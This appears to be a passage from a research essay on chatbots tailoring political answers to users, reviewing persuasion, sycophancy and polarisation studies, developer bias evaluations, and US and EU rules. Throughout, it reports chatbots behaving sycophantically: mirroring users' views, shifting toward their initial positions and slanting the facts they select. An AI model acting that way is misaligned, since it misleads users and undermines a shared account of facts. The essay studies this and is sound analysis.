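After the correction, these results hardly conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with each type of opponent, so their estimate is compatible with anything from no gain to a doubling of the odds. They also randomly assigned participants a side to argue. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to end up closer to the side they had argued. Tailored arguments may therefore have worked partly by keeping people from persuading themselves of their assigned position, which is not a risk for someone who only reads a message.

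A model that sends only one message cannot correct a wrong guess about the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts tailored some messages to the wrong attributes, and these were only half as persuasive as messages for a general audience (3.12 against 6.20 points). The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may also have misjudged what real groups believe, or relied on stereotypes that put readers off. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), correctly tailored donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, while wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worse. A chatbot that misjudges its user may therefore become less persuasive.

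A model without personal data can still learn about people from what they write during a conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, and the total effect of adapting to them could be larger. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this difference came from adaptation.

Still, 0.43 points is small compared with the 8.34 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral reframing were less persuasive than those given this basic instruction. Models told to provide facts and evidence were more persuasive, at 10.60 points, though the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. If this applies to the clinics, a long list of facts about how officials keep control would probably move the first user more than an answer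 that only used that user's vocabulary.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This doesn't rule out larger effects from newer models. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts wrote that they expected other experiments to find some advantage, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

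### Influence without an order to persuade

Unlike ordinary chatbots, the models in those experiments had instructions to persuade people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans either discuss policy with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, or chat about travel as a control. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

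The researchers compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Across 65 proposals, average opinions tended to move in the same direction after the chats as in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable, though they warn that models may change minds in a different way than deliberation does. The comparison is a good reason not to count every change of mind as a harm.

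*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* tests something closer to framing. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one version of GPT-4o that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two versions. Afterwards, they leaned more towards that version's way of reasoning. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rule-based thinking and 0.98 on consequence-based thinking, and two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

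In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, talking to the rule-based version appeared to make people less willing to support new policies on subjects such as vaccination and firearms, even though the model had not been told to argue about those subjects. This result is less secure because it relies on a statistical link between people's moral leanings and their policy views. Lyu and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same model, so they showed that a consistent moral framing can influence people but did not test whether tailoring it to each person adds to the influence.

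### Reinforcement of existing views

Legal arguments are unlikely to change how the permit writer thinks, but they could make him more certain. Suppose he believes there is a 60% chance that opening the clinics would do more good than harm, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The model gives him three supporting arguments. If he treats them as a fair sample, and thinks each would be twice as likely to turn up if opening the clinics really were beneficial, his new odds are

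$$1.5 \times 2^3 = 12$$

or a probability of about 92%. Another user starts at 40%, gets three opposing arguments and falls to about 8%. But if the model would have found three agreeable arguments for anyone, neither user has learned anything about the clinics. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a similar account of how confirming answers can raise certainty without bringing people closer to the truth.

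Whether tailored framing changes people's beliefs depends on whether they allow for the slant. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that they often don't. Brief political conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. The one-sided choice of facts changed their views, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased.

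These chatbots may have been more sycophantic than ordinary ones. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, say the same experiments found no effect from standard models. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also casts doubt on whether chatbots reinforce people's views. In this experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 did not make them more confident in their views even when instructed to. When instructed to weaken their confidence, it did, and the effect lasted up to 21 days.

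In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 participants made decisions about investments, sharing money, public policy and other matters. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet among people who started out leaning in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of the 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% expected the chats to move people further apart. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chat.

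They suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts. This fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more. The explanation works less well for silent framing, because users can discount praise they notice but can't easily discount a selection of facts without knowing what the model left out. Also, most of the decisions were economic, and people may hold partisan views more firmly.

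Nobody seems to have measured the lasting effects on real users of answers that mirror their politics. The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* identifies the same gap and proposes following people for six months. The closest evidence concerns personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who used a sycophantic model over three weeks became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

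In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month, so lasting political effects are plausible. But those conversations pushed people towards positions the researchers had chosen, not ones the users already held.

### Loss of a shared account

Chatbots can give different users different accounts of the same facts. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play users with five sets of political views, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. This goes further than the clinic case, where every answer is accurate. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots also moved towards the user's initial view. The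 rate may be lower in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to keep arguing until they convinced the chatbot or gave up.

A result Burn-Murdoch reported in the Financial Times in March 2026 seems to conflict with this. He found that chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. UnHerd (2026) pointed out that his users were simulated by language models, and the same objection applies to Bisbee and colleagues' work. Both findings could still be right, since a chatbot could soften someone's position while giving them different sources and reasons from everyone else.

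*DeliberationBench* has the advantage of using real participants. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the chats with language models, it did not change significantly (+0.03 points). The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points, but not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy kept the models from bringing people together. A simpler explanation is that participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them, which nobody does in a private chat.

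These studies all measure opinions, sources or facts, so they can't show whether people still understand an issue in the same way. To test that, researchers could give people weeks of tailored answers about the clinics, then ask them to explain what the dispute is about and give the best reason on the other side. If people who agreed on the policy could no longer describe each other's reasons, they would have lost a shared understanding of the dispute without becoming more polarised in their opinions.

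### The case for personalisation and its bounds

A model that gave everyone the same answer would still frame the issue. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the default AI summaries led to slightly more liberal opinions than Wikipedia entries did. Opinions moved only from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal, but a shared default pushes all its readers in the same direction.

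Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that such defaults give a few people a lot of power. Developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 raters, who followed rules written by a small group. In one of their examples, a model asked to describe a wedding put Western customs first. Personalisation could give people answers that respect their own values and more control over the technology. It could also reinforce their biases, invade their privacy and divide them into echo chambers.

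People may also understand an issue better when it is explained in familiar terms. A legal explanation might help the permit writer see what the city can do. However, there is some evidence against this benefit in politics. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics but end up less informed. The same essay reports that Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best and answers that leaned toward the other side least.

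Kirk and colleagues propose a hierarchy of rules based on risk. In a 2023 version, national or international rules set the outer limits, model providers can add their own, and individuals personalise the model within both. This could work well for dangerous instructions or hateful text, which a company can recognise in a single answer. It is less suited to framing, because each of the three clinic answers would pass any reasonable rule about accuracy or safety, and the problem appears only when somebody compares them. A useful limit would have to apply to the pattern of answers across users.

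*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* proposes instead that users pick a perspective from a visible menu, rather than leaving the model to infer one. Users would then know which perspective they are getting, but the answers may still reinforce their existing views. Kirk and colleagues note that inferring traits makes profiling more likely, while explicit feedback can strengthen people's existing selection biases. Someone who chooses the conservative answer every day will know that it is one-sided but may still see few other views.

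### Asking for other views

Asking for both sides takes little effort, and indirect evidence suggests that it helps. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, opinions converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. In two experiments with 1,035 participants, Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that chatbots that argued against people's most polarised views reduced polarisation on those issues. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also reduced polarisation with a chatbot built for the purpose, and the effects persisted after a month. But a static text worked about as well, so a company might not need a conversation to reduce polarisation.

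The main drawback is that people don't enjoy disagreement. In the experiments on sycophantic AI and attitude extremity, participants chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged them, and considered the challenging ones highly biased. Showing several perspectives also gives users more to read, and someone has to decide which perspectives to include. The essay on menus includes a working prototype and some mock-ups, but it doesn't report how users' beliefs changed.

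Asking for both sides can also leave the framing unchanged. A model could give the permit writer a legal case for opening the clinics and a legal case against it without mentioning patients. It would be better to ask for the main considerations on each side, including ones that people with other priorities would raise.

### Changing the product

A company could stop its model from using memory when answering political questions. Since memory had only a small average effect in the Princeton audit, this would probably make little difference to most users, though it might matter a lot for a few. Loaded words and opinions in the current conversation could still affect the answers.

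The company would then have to decide which questions and notes are political. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* tests notes saying that the user distrusts the mainstream media or likes a particular publisher. Liking a publisher could be both a sign of someone's politics and a legitimate request about sources. If the woman without papers asks whether she can use a clinic, removing her history may make the answer less useful.

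Leaving these decisions to users may not be enough. OpenAI's memory FAQ said, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that the system saved the vast majority of notes without being asked. Users who don't know that a note exists are unlikely to switch it off before asking about politics.

Training for consistency would address cues in memory and in the conversation together. Developers could give a model counterfactual pairs of prompts and reward it for answering both similarly. No published experiment appears to have measured how this affects the moral framing of political answers. If the reward required identical answers, the model might stop adapting in useful ways, or learn to give everyone the legality answer. A better goal would be for every answer to a policy question to include the main considerations, while the examples and reading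 level can vary.

Disclosure could help people discount a slant that they otherwise seem to miss. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, people who got a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say that it would best persuade someone somewhat similar to them. From a label such as "this answer uses your saved memories", readers would learn where some of the tailoring came from, but not which considerations were missing.

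Labels could also make people distrust good answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that models become less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. Lower persuasiveness would help if the answer were slanted, but would do harm if the model were correcting a false belief. A notice would be more informative if it let users compare the answer with a version written without their history.

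### Audits and developers' own tests

Outside audits can detect tailoring that no single user would notice, but only if they test the model with different kinds of users. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of whether chatbots gave balanced responses on controversial subjects. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented arguments from both sides. Such a test measures a model's average slant, but not whether the model treats a Democrat and a Republican differently. No one has directly measured how much publishing such audits changes companies' behaviour, either.

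The companies also run similar tests. OpenAI's political bias evaluation from October 2025 uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal, conservative and neutral viewpoints. A model judge checks the answers for problems such as one-sided coverage, political opinions presented as the model's own, and language that dismisses or inflames the user's view. The check for one-sided coverage comes closest to testing framing.

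Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of matching prompts from opposing political sides. It measures whether Claude helps equally well with both prompts, whether it acknowledges opposing arguments, and whether it refuses one side more often than the other.

Both evaluations vary the politics of the request, so they cover part of what happens when users reveal their views. But neither keeps the question the same while changing a stored note about who is asking. A model could pass by giving good arguments for both sides on request, and still give the shelter volunteer an answer about illness and the permit writer one about funding. These tests would measure personalised framing directly if they added a few user profiles, a houseplant control and repeated answers, though this would require more model runs.

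### Legal rules

A July 2025 US executive order aimed at "woke AI" sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the guidance quoted in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". According to the essay, this permits personalised answers when users ask for them and can see the bias. It's less clear whether an old note about a shelter counts as a prompt. The word "intentionally" may also mean the rule doesn't cover tailoring that a company never planned.

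Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that deliberately used someone's fears to mislead them about an election, but it almost certainly would not cover three accurate answers about clinics. The GDPR applies earlier, when a company stores information about a user, and gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions. A company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to store a note that says how someone votes. A note that someone volunteers at a shelter is harder to classify, even though a model may draw political conclusions from it.
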